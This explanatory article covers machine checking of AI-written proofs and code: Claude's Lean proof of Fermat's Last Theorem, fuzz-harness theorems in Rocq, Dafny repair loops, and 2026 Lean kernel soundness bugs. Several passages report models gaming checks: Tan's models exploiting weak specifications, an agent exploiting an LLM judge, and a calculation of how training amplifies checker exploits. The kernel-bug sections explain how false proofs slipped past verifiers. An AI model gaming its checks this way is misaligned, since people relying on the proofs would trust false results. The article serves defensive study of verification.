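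In December 2025, Rute described comparator as "at best, in beta" and did not know whether anyone used it. Anthropic has since called it the standard validation tool, when describing a result that Claude found about the Riemann zeta function. Some smaller projects also use it routinely. In *Updates*, a developer who writes as gasstationmanager describes keeping the theorem statements in a separate folder and automatically running comparator and a similar tool, SafeVerify, against them. The same developer runs a public registry of AI-written proofs, where human experts can approve the statements without having to read the proofs.

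### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

The largest proof checked this way is Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any n greater than 2. The theorem has a long history of mistaken proofs, including 621 in the first year after a large prize was announced in 1908. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in June 1993, but two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap. Wiles took about a year to repair it, eventually with Richard Taylor's help, and published a correct proof in 1995.

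In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* announced the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. Dozens of Claude agents had written it over 11 days in August. The final theorem rests on 29,511 others, whose proofs contain about 533,000 smaller lemmas. The whole proof has about 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times as many as Mathlib, though about 2.5 million of these are generated boilerplate. People supplied the one-line statement of the theorem and occasional suggestions about what to do next, but no mathematics.

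Anthropic's first attempts failed. The agents made some progress, then lost track of what they had already done and stopped working together effectively. According to DAPLab, the Columbia University group that hosts some of the researchers involved, the agents also duplicated each other's work. The agents succeeded after Anthropic moved the project to Prove2Me, a platform these researchers had built for organising large proofs.

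On Prove2Me, each theorem is a "card". An agent can prove a card by assuming the statements of other cards, even if nobody has proved those yet. Lean checks that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, and the platform records which cards depend on which. This lets many agents work at the same time without waiting for one another. When somebody proves the last open card that a theorem depends on, the platform marks the theorem as proved. On the evening of 17 August, proving one such card completed the rest of the argument, up to Fermat's Last Theorem, within seconds.

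This approach is efficient only if the assumed statements are true, so other agents usually reviewed a statement before anyone tried to prove it. These reviews were model-based verification and could be wrong. On the last day, a reviewing agent passed a false lemma. Another agent found a counterexample by calculating a case that the reviewer had only reasoned about. If nobody had noticed, the agents would have wasted time trying to prove the lemma, and every card that depended on it would have stayed open. But the platform would not have marked the final theorem "proved" on the basis of a false lemma, provided that it and Lean worked correctly.

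For the same reason, the early failures did not endanger the result. About 7% of the lines in the final proof, excluding boilerplate, came from the failed attempts. Lean checked those lines with the rest, and the work the agents abandoned was not part of the proof.

Prove2Me itself was a possible source of error, because it checked cards one at a time. If card A assumes card B and card B assumes card A, each passes its own check, but neither has a real proof. About 25 minutes after the last card closed, a Claude agent told the team that the theorem was only "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check". The team then carried out several further checks:

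1. The next morning, they recompiled all 29,511 cards outside the platform.
2. A day later, they built everything as a single Lean project. In such a project, a theorem can use only results that Lean has already accepted, so circular arguments are impossible. The build would have failed if the final theorem had depended on any `sorry` or on any axiom beyond the standard three. It also derived Mathlib's own statement of Fermat's Last Theorem from Claude's.
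3. They ran comparator, which confirmed that the proved statement matched a short reference file that imports only Mathlib. It also replayed the whole proof through Lean's official kernel.
4. They ran nanoda, the independent kernel written in the programming language Rust, with small published changes to make it faster. It accepted every definition and theorem.

The list of axioms also shows that the proof does not use the loophole behind Trail of Bits' joke, because that loophole needs a fourth axiom. Anthropic did all of this checking itself, but it has published the files, so sceptics can repeat the work. A clean build takes nearly six hours on a computer with 96 processor cores and 512 gigabytes of memory.

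Very few people will read the proof. Anthropic removed the comments before publication because they mixed mathematics with the agents' notes to one another. About two in five theorem statements in the proof files also appear word for word in another file. Several famous theorems appear only in the restricted form that the argument needs, and the project's documentation warns against citing them as the general versions. These restrictions do not weaken the final theorem, and comparator checked its statement.

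The proof is also hard to maintain. When Lean moved from version 4.30 to 4.33, with a matching change in Mathlib, 26% of the main proof files had to change, and 19% needed individual repairs. The kernel's acceptance of the old files is still valid, but anyone who wants to build on them with newer software has to keep repairing and rechecking them.

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, has a five-year grant to lead a project formalising the same theorem by hand. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Buzzard thinks the result reveals nothing about mathematics, since the theorem already had an accepted proof. But he told Anthropic that such techniques could find errors in published papers and help check new mathematics from language models, which people now do slowly and at great cost.

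### 722 manuscripts and a wrong sign

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a large number of new mathematics papers. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that an internal model wrote the papers, which described progress on 372 problems in geometry, algebra, computer science and other subjects. If a paper comes without proof code that a computer can check, somebody has to check the argument by reading it or translate it into a language such as Lean so that a computer can check it.

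OpenAI withdrew three of the papers the next day because a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two used a construction that depended on that argument. In the Fermat project, such a mistake would have left the two later results open until somebody repaired the earlier one, but nothing stopped all three manuscripts from appearing as finished papers.

It is unclear whether any of the three papers came with Lean code. If one did, the code could not have contained the full faulty argument unless it exploited a bug, because the kernel would have rejected the step with the wrong sign. The code could still have covered only part of the paper, or proved a slightly different theorem. A reader who finds Lean code attached to a paper therefore needs to know which of the paper's claims it proves, and a challenge file for the main theorem would make that much easier to see.

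Some mathematicians now wait for Lean to check a proof before they announce the result. In September 2026, Tristan Buckmaster announced three results related to the equations of fluid flow, all with proofs that Lean had checked. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, notes that he held back a fourth because Lean had not finished checking it.

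## How is machine-generated code checked for security?

Code from a language model can go through several kinds of deterministic check, some of which establish much more than others. A compiler accepts many programs that crash on their first input, whereas a proof can rule out crashes on every input it covers. Even "formally verified" means many different things to different people, as Keles (2026) points out in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*.

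### Five checks on one faulty function

Suppose a developer asks a model for a C function that reads a stream of data in pieces. The stream has a fixed size, and `pos` records how much of it the program has already read. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, discuss a function much like this one:

```
size_t read_some(Stream *s, char *out, size_t want) {
    if (s->pos >= s->size) return 0;       // nothing left to read
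    if (want > s->size) want = s->size;    // wrong limit
    memcpy(out, s->data + s->pos, want);   // copy the bytes
    s->pos += want;
    return want;
}
```

The third line should limit the request to the remaining bytes, `s->size - s->pos`, but it uses the size of the whole stream instead. If a program opens a 64-byte stream and requests 40 bytes twice, the second read starts at byte 40 and runs 16 bytes past the end. Those 16 bytes could contain anything the program stores next to the stream, such as part of a password.

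| Check | What acceptance establishes | Result for the faulty function |
|---|---|---|
| Compiling and type checking | Every value has the type that its use requires | Accepted |
| Tests | The program behaved as expected in the cases tried | Accepted, unless a test reads past the end |
| Static analysis | The tool found nothing that its rules forbid | Depends on the rules |
| Model checking | No run within the explored limits breaks the property | Accepted with a limit of one read, rejected with two |
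| Full proof | No run that the theorem covers breaks the property | No proof exists if the theorem covers repeated reads |

The compiler confirms that `want` is a number and `out` is an address, but C's types do not record how many bytes remain. Rust normally checks such limits while the program runs and would stop the program at the second read. That protects the password, but an attacker who only wants to crash the program would still succeed.

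A test that reads all 64 bytes at once passes, and so does one that reads 20 bytes twice. Fuzzing tries far more cases, but only through a harness, a small program that gives each generated input to the code under test. If the harness opens the stream, reads once and closes it, the fuzzer cannot cause a second read, however much it varies the data.

Static analysis tools examine code without running it. A tool that looks for copies without a length check may miss this flaw, because a length check comes just before the copy. Other tools are sound for certain properties and flag every copy they cannot show to be safe. They would catch this flaw, but they also raise false alarms. Passing one of these sound tools can establish more than passing a limited model check, so the order in the table is only approximate.

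A model checker explores every state that a system can reach or, if there are too many, every run up to some limit. With a limit of two reads, it would find the flaw and return the calls that trigger it. A limited search can miss flaws that appear only after the limit. For example, if `pos` were a 32-bit number, it would wrap round to zero after 4 gigabytes and the program would start rereading the stream, but a search limited to ten short reads would not find this.

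A full proof covers any number of reads with a single argument. Like the earlier proof about a counter that is always even, it relies on a statement that stays true throughout, called an invariant. For the corrected function, the invariant is that `pos` never exceeds `size`:

1. It is true at the start, because `pos` is 0.
2. It stays true, because a read copies at most `size - pos` bytes and then moves `pos` forward by that number.
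3. It rules out the flaw, because every copy ends at or before the end of the stream.

The second step fails for the faulty function. But if the theorem covers only a harness that reads once, the proof succeeds with the flaw still in the code.

A proof may also be about a design, not the code that implements it. Category Labs, which is verifying parts of the Monad blockchain, gives an example of code that diverged from a model the team had proved correct. In another case, a proof about the C++ code itself exposed undefined behaviour (an operation whose result the language does not define) that an ordinary review by Claude had missed.

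### Finding a flaw and ruling flaws out

A single proof of concept shows that a program has a flaw, but showing that the flaw is absent means ruling it out for every possible input. The number of possible inputs under 64 megabytes has more than 150 million digits. If a computer had tested a billion inputs every second since the Big Bang, the number tested would have 27 digits. For most programs, ruling out a flaw therefore requires an argument that covers many inputs at once.

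Even a reproducible crash needs some interpretation, because the fault may be in the harness, the test program that calls the library. FuzzingBrain's *Three Gates Before We File* describes a check that reviews the calls leading to each crash and looks for harness errors, such as using memory the harness had already freed. Without such a check, the library's developers may receive a report about a bug that isn't in their code.

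Some flaws do not cause a crash. For example, a web shop may show one customer another customer's invoice and keep running normally. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls these flaws logic bugs and says they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. A test that recognises a logic bug and a proof that none exists need the same rule about what should have happened. Anthropic tried four ways of using language models to find logic bugs, and the simplest methods worked best.

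### Dafny, Verus and the repair loop

In a verification-aware language, programmers write the specification next to the code, and a verifier tries to prove that the code meets it. Dafny is one such language, and Verus offers something similar for Rust. This Dafny method calculates how many bytes a read may copy:

```
method BytesToCopy(size: nat, pos: nat, want: nat) returns (n: nat)
  requires pos <= size
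  ensures n <= want && pos + n <= size
{
  if want <= size - pos { n := want; }
  else { n := size - pos; }
}
```

The `requires` line states what must be true when another part of the program calls the method, and the `ensures` line states what must be true when the method finishes. Dafny turns these conditions and the code into logical formulas and passes them to an SMT solver, a program that looks for a proof automatically. If a model repeated the mistake from the C function and compared `want` with `size`, Dafny would report that it could not prove the `ensures` line. For example, with a size of 64, a position of 40 and a request for 40 bytes, `pos + n` would be 80, which is more than 64.

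A language model can work in a loop with Dafny, as it can with Lean, using each report from the verifier to revise its code or annotations until the program is accepted or the loop reaches a set limit. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) recommends using language models to generate invariants and other annotations, because they can keep producing candidates, and using a checker that contains no AI to test the results, because the models make mistakes.

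How often the loop succeeds depends heavily on the model and the task. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained open-source models by rewarding them for programs that Dafny accepted. The share of programs accepted rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but partly because the models learned to exploit weak specifications. (The specification above has a similar weakness, since a method that always sets `n` to 0 would pass.) Tan then removed tasks with weak specifications and let the model revise its work over several turns. On the remaining tasks, training raised the success rate from 9.7% to 31.1%.

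Tan also tested ways of organising the loop in Lean without training the model further. On a pilot set of programming tasks, a loop that only asked the model to repair its errors solved 46.2%. When the software also split each proof into smaller goals and had the model revise failed proofs, the loop solved 69.2%.

On another Lean benchmark, VERINA, Tan's method solved 7 of 42 previously unsolved tasks. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) cites a score of 96.8% on VERINA that the company Harmonic had already announced in 2025. Real libraries are harder, and Tan describes the first results as weak on a benchmark hened from a cryptography library that the messaging app Signal uses. For Verus, *VeruSAGE* (Yang, Neamtu and colleagues, 2025) collects 849 proof tasks from eight Rust systems that people had already verified, so that researchers can measure progress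 on this kind of code.

Stronger models can also work on long proofs with human help. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 7,800-line Rocq proof in about 96 hours, showing that one stage of a compiler preserves the meaning of programs. The post's author, one of the compiler's developers, had previously spent several months on a comparable proof. The author wrote none of the new proof, but chose what Claude should work on next and explained the reasoning when it got stuck. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* likewise found that Claude Code could complete many complex steps alone but needed a human "project manager".

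### When a model checker is the judge

Specifications for controllers often describe what a system must do over unlimited time. A specification for traffic lights might require that two crossing roads never have green at the same time and that every waiting car eventually gets a green light. Linear temporal logic (LTL) expresses such requirements as formulas. No finite test can confirm the second requirement, but a model checker can if the controller has a manageable number of states.

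*Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?* (Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis, 2026) tested language models on designing controllers from LTL specifications, using 433 competition problems that all have a solution. It compared them with ltlsynt, a conventional program whose method guarantees that any controller it produces is correct. The model checker nuXmv checked the results of both.

GPT-5 had one attempt at each problem. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model, had unlimited attempts within ten minutes, but each attempt used the same prompt, with no information about why earlier ones had failed. Both models wrote their answers in two formats: AIGER, a bare list of logic gates, and SMV, a more readable language with named variables.

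| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| ltlsynt | 396 |
| GPT-5, SMV | 229 |
| GPT-5, AIGER | 150 |
| Qwen, SMV | 50 |
| Qwen, AIGER | 4 |

The conventional program was also faster, taking about 5 seconds on average for a problem it solved, compared with 107 seconds for GPT-5 with SMV. However, GPT-5 solved five problems that no other method could. Both language models are now well out of date, and GPT-5 might have done better with more attempts. Running GPT-5 on all the problems in SMV cost about $40, or 17 cents for each one it solved.

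Half of Qwen's correct SMV answers took nine attempts or more, and one took 135. Even at a temperature of 0.8, Qwen often produced the same wrong controller again.

GPT-5 produced 361 answers in SMV before its token budget ran out. The model checker accepted 229 and rejected 91, of which 51 contained syntax errors and 40 broke the specification. It could not decide the other 41 within the time limit or with ten more minutes. The model checker also ran out of time on 42 of ltlsynt's answers, but these are counted as solved in the table because ltlsynt guarantees that its answers are correct.

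The researchers had to add two conditions that the LTL formulas did not express. A controller that gets stuck can satisfy a formula trivially, so they used nuXmv to check that a next step always exists. The controllers also had to be deterministic, so the researchers fed the same inputs to two copies of each one and checked that both always reached the same state. All 50 of Qwen's SMV solutions passed, as did 225 of GPT-5's, and the researchers confirmed GPT-5's other four by hand.

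### How a fuzz test becomes a theorem

The project by Anthropic and Theorem took its specifications from fuzz tests that developers had already written. Each of the 239 entry points is a harness for one of the 123 libraries. If the library works properly, the harness should finish normally on any input, and the project turned that expectation into a theorem. Lim and colleagues describe the procedure:

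1. A compiler combines the library and its harness into a single program for RISC-V, a family of processors with a relatively simple set of instructions. For C and C++ code, it adds checks that turn hidden memory errors and undefined behaviour into crashes.
2. Software combines this program with Theorem's mathematical model of the processor and of Linux, and generates the statement that the program never crashes. Nobody writes any part of this statement by hand.
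3. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, whose kernel checks it, much as Lean's does.
4. If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library. The software then generates a new statement about the patched program, and Claude proves that instead.

The theorem is that the compiled program finishes normally for every input smaller than 64 megabytes, every memory layout, and every sequence of operating system responses that the model allows. This rules out endless loops, memory errors and failed assertions. An assertion is a condition that developers write into a program so that it stops if the condition is false.

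Some harnesses contain assertions about results. For example, a harness may compress data, decompress it, and check that the original comes back. Proving that this harness never fails also proves that decompression recovers the original data on every input the theorem covers.

The machine model has to define what each RISC-V instruction does to the processor's registers and memory, and how Linux may respond to the program. According to EconoTimes, it covers single-threaded programs with a fixed memory budget. All of a program's code must be in one file, so that it loads no other libraries when it starts. The theorem is about machine code, so a compiler bug cannot invalidate it.

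The 64-megabyte limit is a setting in the specification. Anthropic could raise it, but Claude would then have to redo the proof. The limit is high enough to include some inputs that fuzzing is unlikely to try, and Claude found bugs that appear only when the input is tens of megabytes long.

According to OpenNET, the hundreds of bugs that Claude found include some logic bugs and a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of the zlib compression format conforms to the published standard.

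In another part of the project, Claude wrote a new interpreter in Rust for a subset of Python and used Verus to prove that it follows a formal description of how CPython, the standard Python interpreter, behaves. That description might have been wrong, so the researchers also ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs in both interpreters. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the remaining 850 or so differences were due to known edge cases.

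### Twenty person-years and a few weeks

The proofs, which nobody has to read, come to about 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). A typical program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 per instruction.

The best-known comparison is with the seL4 kernel. Building it took only about two person-years, a tenth of the time spent on the proof.

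| | seL4 | Anthropic and Theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Code | One kernel of 8,700 lines | 239 test programs for 123 libraries |
| Property | The kernel does what a detailed specification describes | The program finishes normally on every input under 64 megabytes |
| Length of proof | 200,000 lines | About 180 million lines |
| Time | 20 person-years | A few weeks |

At seL4's rate of 10,000 lines per person-year, 180 million lines would have taken 18,000 person-years, but this greatly overstates the difference because line count is a poor measure of a proof's difficulty. The seL4 team also proved a much stronger property and had to write the specification first, which Anthropic avoided by reusing the fuzz tests.

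People still did some of the work. Anthropic's announcement has 15 authors. If they had all worked on the project full time for a month, they would have put in 15 person-months, not counting any earlier work on the machine model.

Generating the proofs also takes a lot of computing. If a line averages ten tokens, the finished proofs alone contain about 1.8 billion tokens, and Claude also had to generate its reasoning and failed attempts. The improvements that Lim and colleagues say the method needs include lower token use and ways to reuse a proof when several libraries depend on the same code.

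### What these theorems leave out

Anyone who relies on one of the proofs has to trust that the harness and the theorem express the right property, that the machine model matches real computers, and that Rocq and the computer running it work correctly. The machine model leaves out hardware faults.

The project also leaves out the machines that most people use. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, quotes Anthropic's acknowledgement that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors, and with glibc, the usual C library on Linux. The project used musl, a simpler alternative. Even a function that compares two pieces of text has 316 instructions in the glibc version that Leip's team had to analyse, compared with 14 in the musl version for RISC-V.

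The security companies Zellic and V12 have since built a model of x86 in Lean and proved a security property of a complete program linked with glibc. Their theorem assumes a particular processor and allows the program to crash while glibc starts up, before the program's own code begins. Like Anthropic's model, theirs covers only single-threaded programs with all their code in one file.

Another limitation is that the fuzz tests exercise only part of each library. Lim and colleagues found that the harnesses for 29 of the libraries used an average of 22.1% of the functions each library offers to other programs. They generated broader harnesses that use 89.3% and call the functions in any permitted order, so a theorem about one of these would cover repeated reads from the same stream. Running the new harnesses as ordinary tests has already exposed new bugs. Proving theorems about them will be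 harder because the proofs need invariants that hold after any sequence of calls. The researchers have published the harnesses as a challenge.

### When correct code fails

If the model leaves out the `requires` line in the Dafny example, Dafny rejects the method because `pos` might be larger than `size`, even if the rest of the program never lets that happen. Dafny reports only that it could not find a proof, so the model has to work out whether the code is wrong or an annotation is missing. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) notes that most software developers have never learned the logic behind such annotations, and presents a tool that uses language models to suggest them.

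Sometimes the solver fails even when it has every fact it needs. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) attributes this to statements about all the members of a collection, interactions between assertions, and large numbers of facts. It also warns that the complete program must pass under Dafny's own settings, even if each part has been proved separately. The paper sets out a ten-step procedure in which Claude Code uses test and verification results to decide what to do next.

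Anthropic also had targets that Claude could not prove, and is publishing their specifications so that others can try. Until someone proves them, a user who needs a guarantee has to wait or use different software.

Developers can sometimes change code to make it easier to prove correct. The company Runtime Verification rewrote some of the Linux kernel's C code in Rust, which an existing tool can translate into Lean. The company has proved the central fact about a known security flaw, but the full theorem still needs four smaller results. A proof about the Rust version applies to the C version only if someone can show that the two behave the same way.

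Changing a program can make it easy to prove safe by making it useless. For example, a program that exits immediately on every input never crashes. In the project by Anthropic and Theorem, Claude lost credit for changing a library, but regained some by proving which inputs a patch affected. The project also logged and audited every patch. A proof about the patched code does not apply to the original, so even a sensible patch protects users only after they install it.

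## How do deterministic checkers fail?

A machine-checked proof is only as reliable as the program that checked it. Between July and September 2026, people working with language models found several bugs that let Lean's official kernel accept false theorems. A deterministic checker with such a bug gives the same wrong result on every run, so rerunning it does not reveal the mistake.

### How a generator finds a bug without looking for one

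Suppose one in 50 of a model's attempts to prove a statement is correct, and one in 100,000 happens to exploit a bug in the checker. Then about one in 2,000 of the accepted proofs is wrong. But if the statement is false, every accepted proof exploits the bug. At the same rate, the first one takes 100,000 attempts on average, which a large team of agents can make. A checker bug therefore does the most damage on hard open problems, where correct proofs are rare or don't exist and people are willing to pay for many attempts.

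Training can make a rare exploit common. Suppose honest work passes the checker 30% of the time, while an exploit that the model uses in one attempt in 100,000 always passes. If each round of training makes the model use an approach in proportion to its share of the accepted attempts, the ratio of exploits to honest attempts grows by a factor of about 3.3 (1/0.3) per round. After ten rounds, the model uses the exploit in more than half of its attempts. If honest work passes 90% of the time, this takes 110 rounds, so the risk is greatest when the tasks are too hard for the model. The calculation assumes that the model makes enough attempts for the exploit to appear in the first round. The model doesn't need to intend to cheat, because the training depends only on which attempts the checker accepts.

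The Gaia2 agent learned to exploit a language model judge in this way, and Tan's models learned to exploit weak specifications. Bugs in Lean's kernel are harder to trigger by accident. The recent ones required definitions or proof data that ordinary Lean source code does not produce. These usually came from a program that passed them directly to the kernel. A model that writes only standard proof scripts is unlikely to trigger such a bug, but a model that can also write these programs is much more likely to.

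### The Collatz "disproof"

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and otherwise multiply it by 3 and add 1. Starting from 6, for example, the sequence is 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. According to the Machine Logic blog post *Why is it all in the kernel?*, mathematicians have tried to settle the conjecture for nearly a century.

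On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the conjecture. It contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's official kernel and a recent version of nanoda accepted it. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False`, a statement that should have no proof in Lean and from which every other statement follows. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan's report and released it the same day.

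Leonardo de Moura then published a postmortem, which skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The bug concerned types with parameters. For example, "list of whole numbers" is the type "list" with the parameter "whole number". Programmers can define a new type by using it inside another, such as a tree whose branches form a list of smaller trees. The kernel handles such a definition by generating an auxiliary type and checking that. But if the contents of the outer type don't use one of its parameters, that parameter disappears from the auxiliary type. The kernel therefore never checked what the programmer had put there, and could accept an expression that made no sense.

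The kernel usually catches mistakes made by the rest of Lean. In this case, the part of Lean that reads ordinary files checked the parameters but the kernel did not, so the faulty definition got through when a program sent it straight to the kernel. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), using comparator with only the official kernel did not help, because the bug also affected exported proofs.

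Nanoda did check the parameter, but it had an unrelated bug. Some expressions extract one component from a structured value, such as the x-coordinate from a point, and name the value's type. Nanoda did not check that the named type matched the value. The Collatz proof contained an invalid expression of this kind, which Lean's kernel never inspected and nanoda wrongly accepted.

Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and it had been fixed a week before Gopinathan's report, so only users with an older version were at risk. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the Lean fix, suggested that several such bugs came to light at about the same time because models had recently become good enough to find them.

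The security company VulnCheck rates the bug a medium-severity vulnerability, with a score of 6.8 out of 10, and lists every version of Lean 4 before 4.32.2 as affected (*Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections*).

### Searches with language models

In March 2026, Stérin used Claude Opus 4.6 to search proof checkers for bugs of this kind. It found seven proofs of falsehood in Rocq, none in Lean's official kernel, and some in other Lean kernels. Stérin cautions that experts did not help equally with each system, so the counts do not reliably show which is safest. If VulnCheck's list of versions is right, Lean's official kernel already had the Collatz bug at the time, and the search missed it.

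Six days before the Collatz fix, Lean's developers released a fix for a bug in the official kernel that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol (Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.32.1*, 2026). The bug, issue #14484, involved free variables, which are names that nothing in the surrounding expression defines. The kernel checked that ordinary definitions and theorems contained none, but it did not check opaque definitions, whose contents Lean hides from later proofs. A hostile program could exploit this only by running in the same process as the kernel, where it already had simpler ways to make Lean accept a false proof. The bug did not affect comparator.

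After the Collatz case, the developers reviewed the kernel more broadly. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists twelve changes, released on 10 August. Five of them, including the two July fixes, corrected definite soundness bugs. Two of those bugs could mislead someone who used comparator without a second kernel. Most of the other changes were precautionary.

The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describes three more bugs that made it possible to prove `False`. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found them with the company's internal models, and Lean's developers fixed them in September.

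One bug in Lean's kernel came from storing equalities to save time. The kernel often has to decide whether two expressions are equal by Lean's rules, and its test sometimes misses that they are. It may find that A equals B and that B equals C, but not that A equals C. The kernel stored the equalities it had found in groups, so A and C ended up in the same group anyway. Whether it treated them as equal could then depend on which comparisons it had made before. A carefully constructed definition could get opposite answers at different stages, and the kernel would generate a rule that contradicted its own type.

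Another bug in Lean's kernel allowed data to be extracted from a proof. Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, so the kernel must block this extraction, because two "equal" proofs could otherwise give different data. The kernel tested whether something was a proposition, but it treated an inconclusive result as a "no" and allowed the extraction. It now rejects the whole proof when the test is inconclusive.

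Both bugs made a normally harmless mistake dangerous. A checker that rejects a correct proof is still sound, but a wrong "no" to a question inside the checker can later cause it to wrongly accept a proof. A reviewer therefore has to check how the checker uses each "no", and whether it ever treats an undetermined answer as a "no".

The third bug was in Lean's memory management, not its logic. Lean counts how many places are using each piece of data so that it can free the memory when the count reaches zero. The counter had only 32 bits, and on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, someone could make it overflow. Lean would then free memory that the kernel was still using, which an attacker could exploit to prove `False`.

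The same release requires a newer version of GMP, a library for calculating with very large numbers, because bugs in older versions could lead Lean to accept false results in rare cases. Someone who read only the logical part of the kernel would have missed both problems. The trusted base of the official kernel therefore includes Lean's memory management and GMP as well as the code for the rules of logic.

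### A contradiction outside the kernel

Trail of Bits' joke proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, also from September 2026, did not rely on a bug in the kernel. Lean can prove some statements by running a compiled program and accepting the result. This is much faster than carrying out each step in the kernel, but safe only if the compiled program matches the definition that Lean uses in proofs.

While using GPT-5.6 to try out a new method of code review, Trail of Bits found a Lean function whose definition and compiled program gave different results. The function extracts part of a text. For a request for one byte at an extremely large position, the definition returned an empty text, but the compiled program returned the whole original text. The kernel could prove the first result, and Lean accepted the second from the compiled program. Together, these results implied that an empty text was equal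 to a non-empty one, a contradiction from which any statement can be proved.

A Lean developer proposed a fix for the underlying memory error about 90 minutes after Trail of Bits reported the problem, and the fix was merged after roughly three hours. Correcting the remaining disagreement took five days.

Similar disagreements are possible wherever Lean has one definition for proofs and another for running programs. Lean had no logical definition of floating-point numbers until version 4.33.0 in August 2026, so before then there could be no such disagreement about them. The developers compared the new definition with the compiled arithmetic on a standard set of test cases, which makes a disagreement less likely but does not rule one out.

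A reader can spot the joke proof by its extra axiom, but the Collatz bug allowed a proof of `False` with no extra axioms. Checking the axioms shows which ones a proof uses, but not whether the kernel applied its rules correctly.

### How independent are the other kernels?

The usual defence against a bug in one kernel is to run a second one as well. Suppose each kernel has a 10% chance, at any given time, of having a bug that some attacker knows how to exploit. If these chances are independent, the chance that two kernels both have such a bug is 1%, and the chance that three all do is 0.1%.

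This calculation concerns the chance that each kernel has some bug, not that they share one. A single false proof can get past two kernels through different bugs, as the Collatz case shows. Because the official kernel ignored the parameter completely, the proof could contain anything there, including an expression that exploited a different bug in nanoda.

Users also need to keep every kernel they run up to date. Once developers publish a fix, anyone can read what was wrong with the old version. For someone who hasn't updated, the chance that an attacker knows of a bug may be close to 100%, and an outdated second kernel then adds little protection.

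The three best-known Lean kernels give a small test of how independent such programs are in practice.

| Bug | Official kernel | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked type parameter (July) | Affected | Not affected | Affected |
| Stored comparisons (September) | Affected | Not affected | Not reported |
| "Cannot tell" treated as "no" (September) | Affected | Affected | Probably not affected |
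| Overflowing counter (September) | Affected | Not affected | Possibly affected |

Lean4lean had the Collatz bug because its code for handling such types was ported from the official kernel. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* describes the checker as "not really an independent implementation" and says it probably shares some of the official kernel's bugs. Lean4lean is also written in Lean, so it may have been exposed to the overflowing counter. Nanoda is written in Rust and does not use Lean's memory management.

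Nanoda accepted a proof that extracted data from a proposition, and lean4lean probably would not have. Two programmers who write separate code from the same description can make the same mistake, while someone who copies existing code may correct a mistake in it. So a kernel's origin is only a rough guide to its bugs.

This bug also weakens one of the checks on Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic ran the proof through the official kernel and nanoda in August, when both probably still had the bug, so their agreement could not rule out that the proof relies on it. That is very unlikely to happen by accident, because triggering the bug takes a specially constructed definition. Anyone with a large enough computer can run the published files through corrected versions of both kernels.

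The Lean Kernel Arena compares a broader range of checkers. In February 2026 it had five, three of them complete kernels, according to a forum update by Breitner. By 28 November it listed 36, written in languages that included COBOL, Fortran and assembly, and tested them on 97 invalid proofs. Nine of the 36 accepted at least one. The official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean rejected all 97.

There are fewer separate designs than checkers. For example, kefir and kefir-wasm are builds of the same version of one program, as are metalean-slow and metalean-fast. The experimental checker sonanoda is a modified copy of nanoda that skips one kind of comparison to save time (Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"*). A user who ran both would learn little more than from running nanoda alone.

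Mistakes also overlap between checkers with no obvious connection. One invalid proof got past six of the 36 checkers. Counting metalean's two entries as one, and nanoclo and its Fortran namesake as one, leaves four programs, which wrongly accepted between two and six proofs each. If each had made its mistakes at random among the 97 proofs, the chance that all four would share one is about one in 5,000. They probably overlap because some rules of Lean's logic are harder to implement than others, so different programmers get the same ones wrong. None of the four is an established kernel, but established kernels have to implement the same rules.

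Extra kernels can also reject correct proofs. Lean4lean wrongly rejected seven of the Arena's 150 valid proofs, including a 1.5-gigabyte one called navier-stokes-euler, which the official kernel accepted. Requiring every kernel to agree would therefore exclude some valid proofs. Treating a disagreement as a reason to investigate may be more practical, since one of the kernels must be wrong or incomplete.

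### What a verified kernel leaves open

Developers can prove that a kernel is correct instead of relying on agreement between kernels. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2026) describes a kernel written in Lean so that Lean can check proofs about it. Carneiro has proved parts of it correct, and the work exposed a soundness bug that has since been fixed. The verified parts evidently did not include the code with the Collatz bug.

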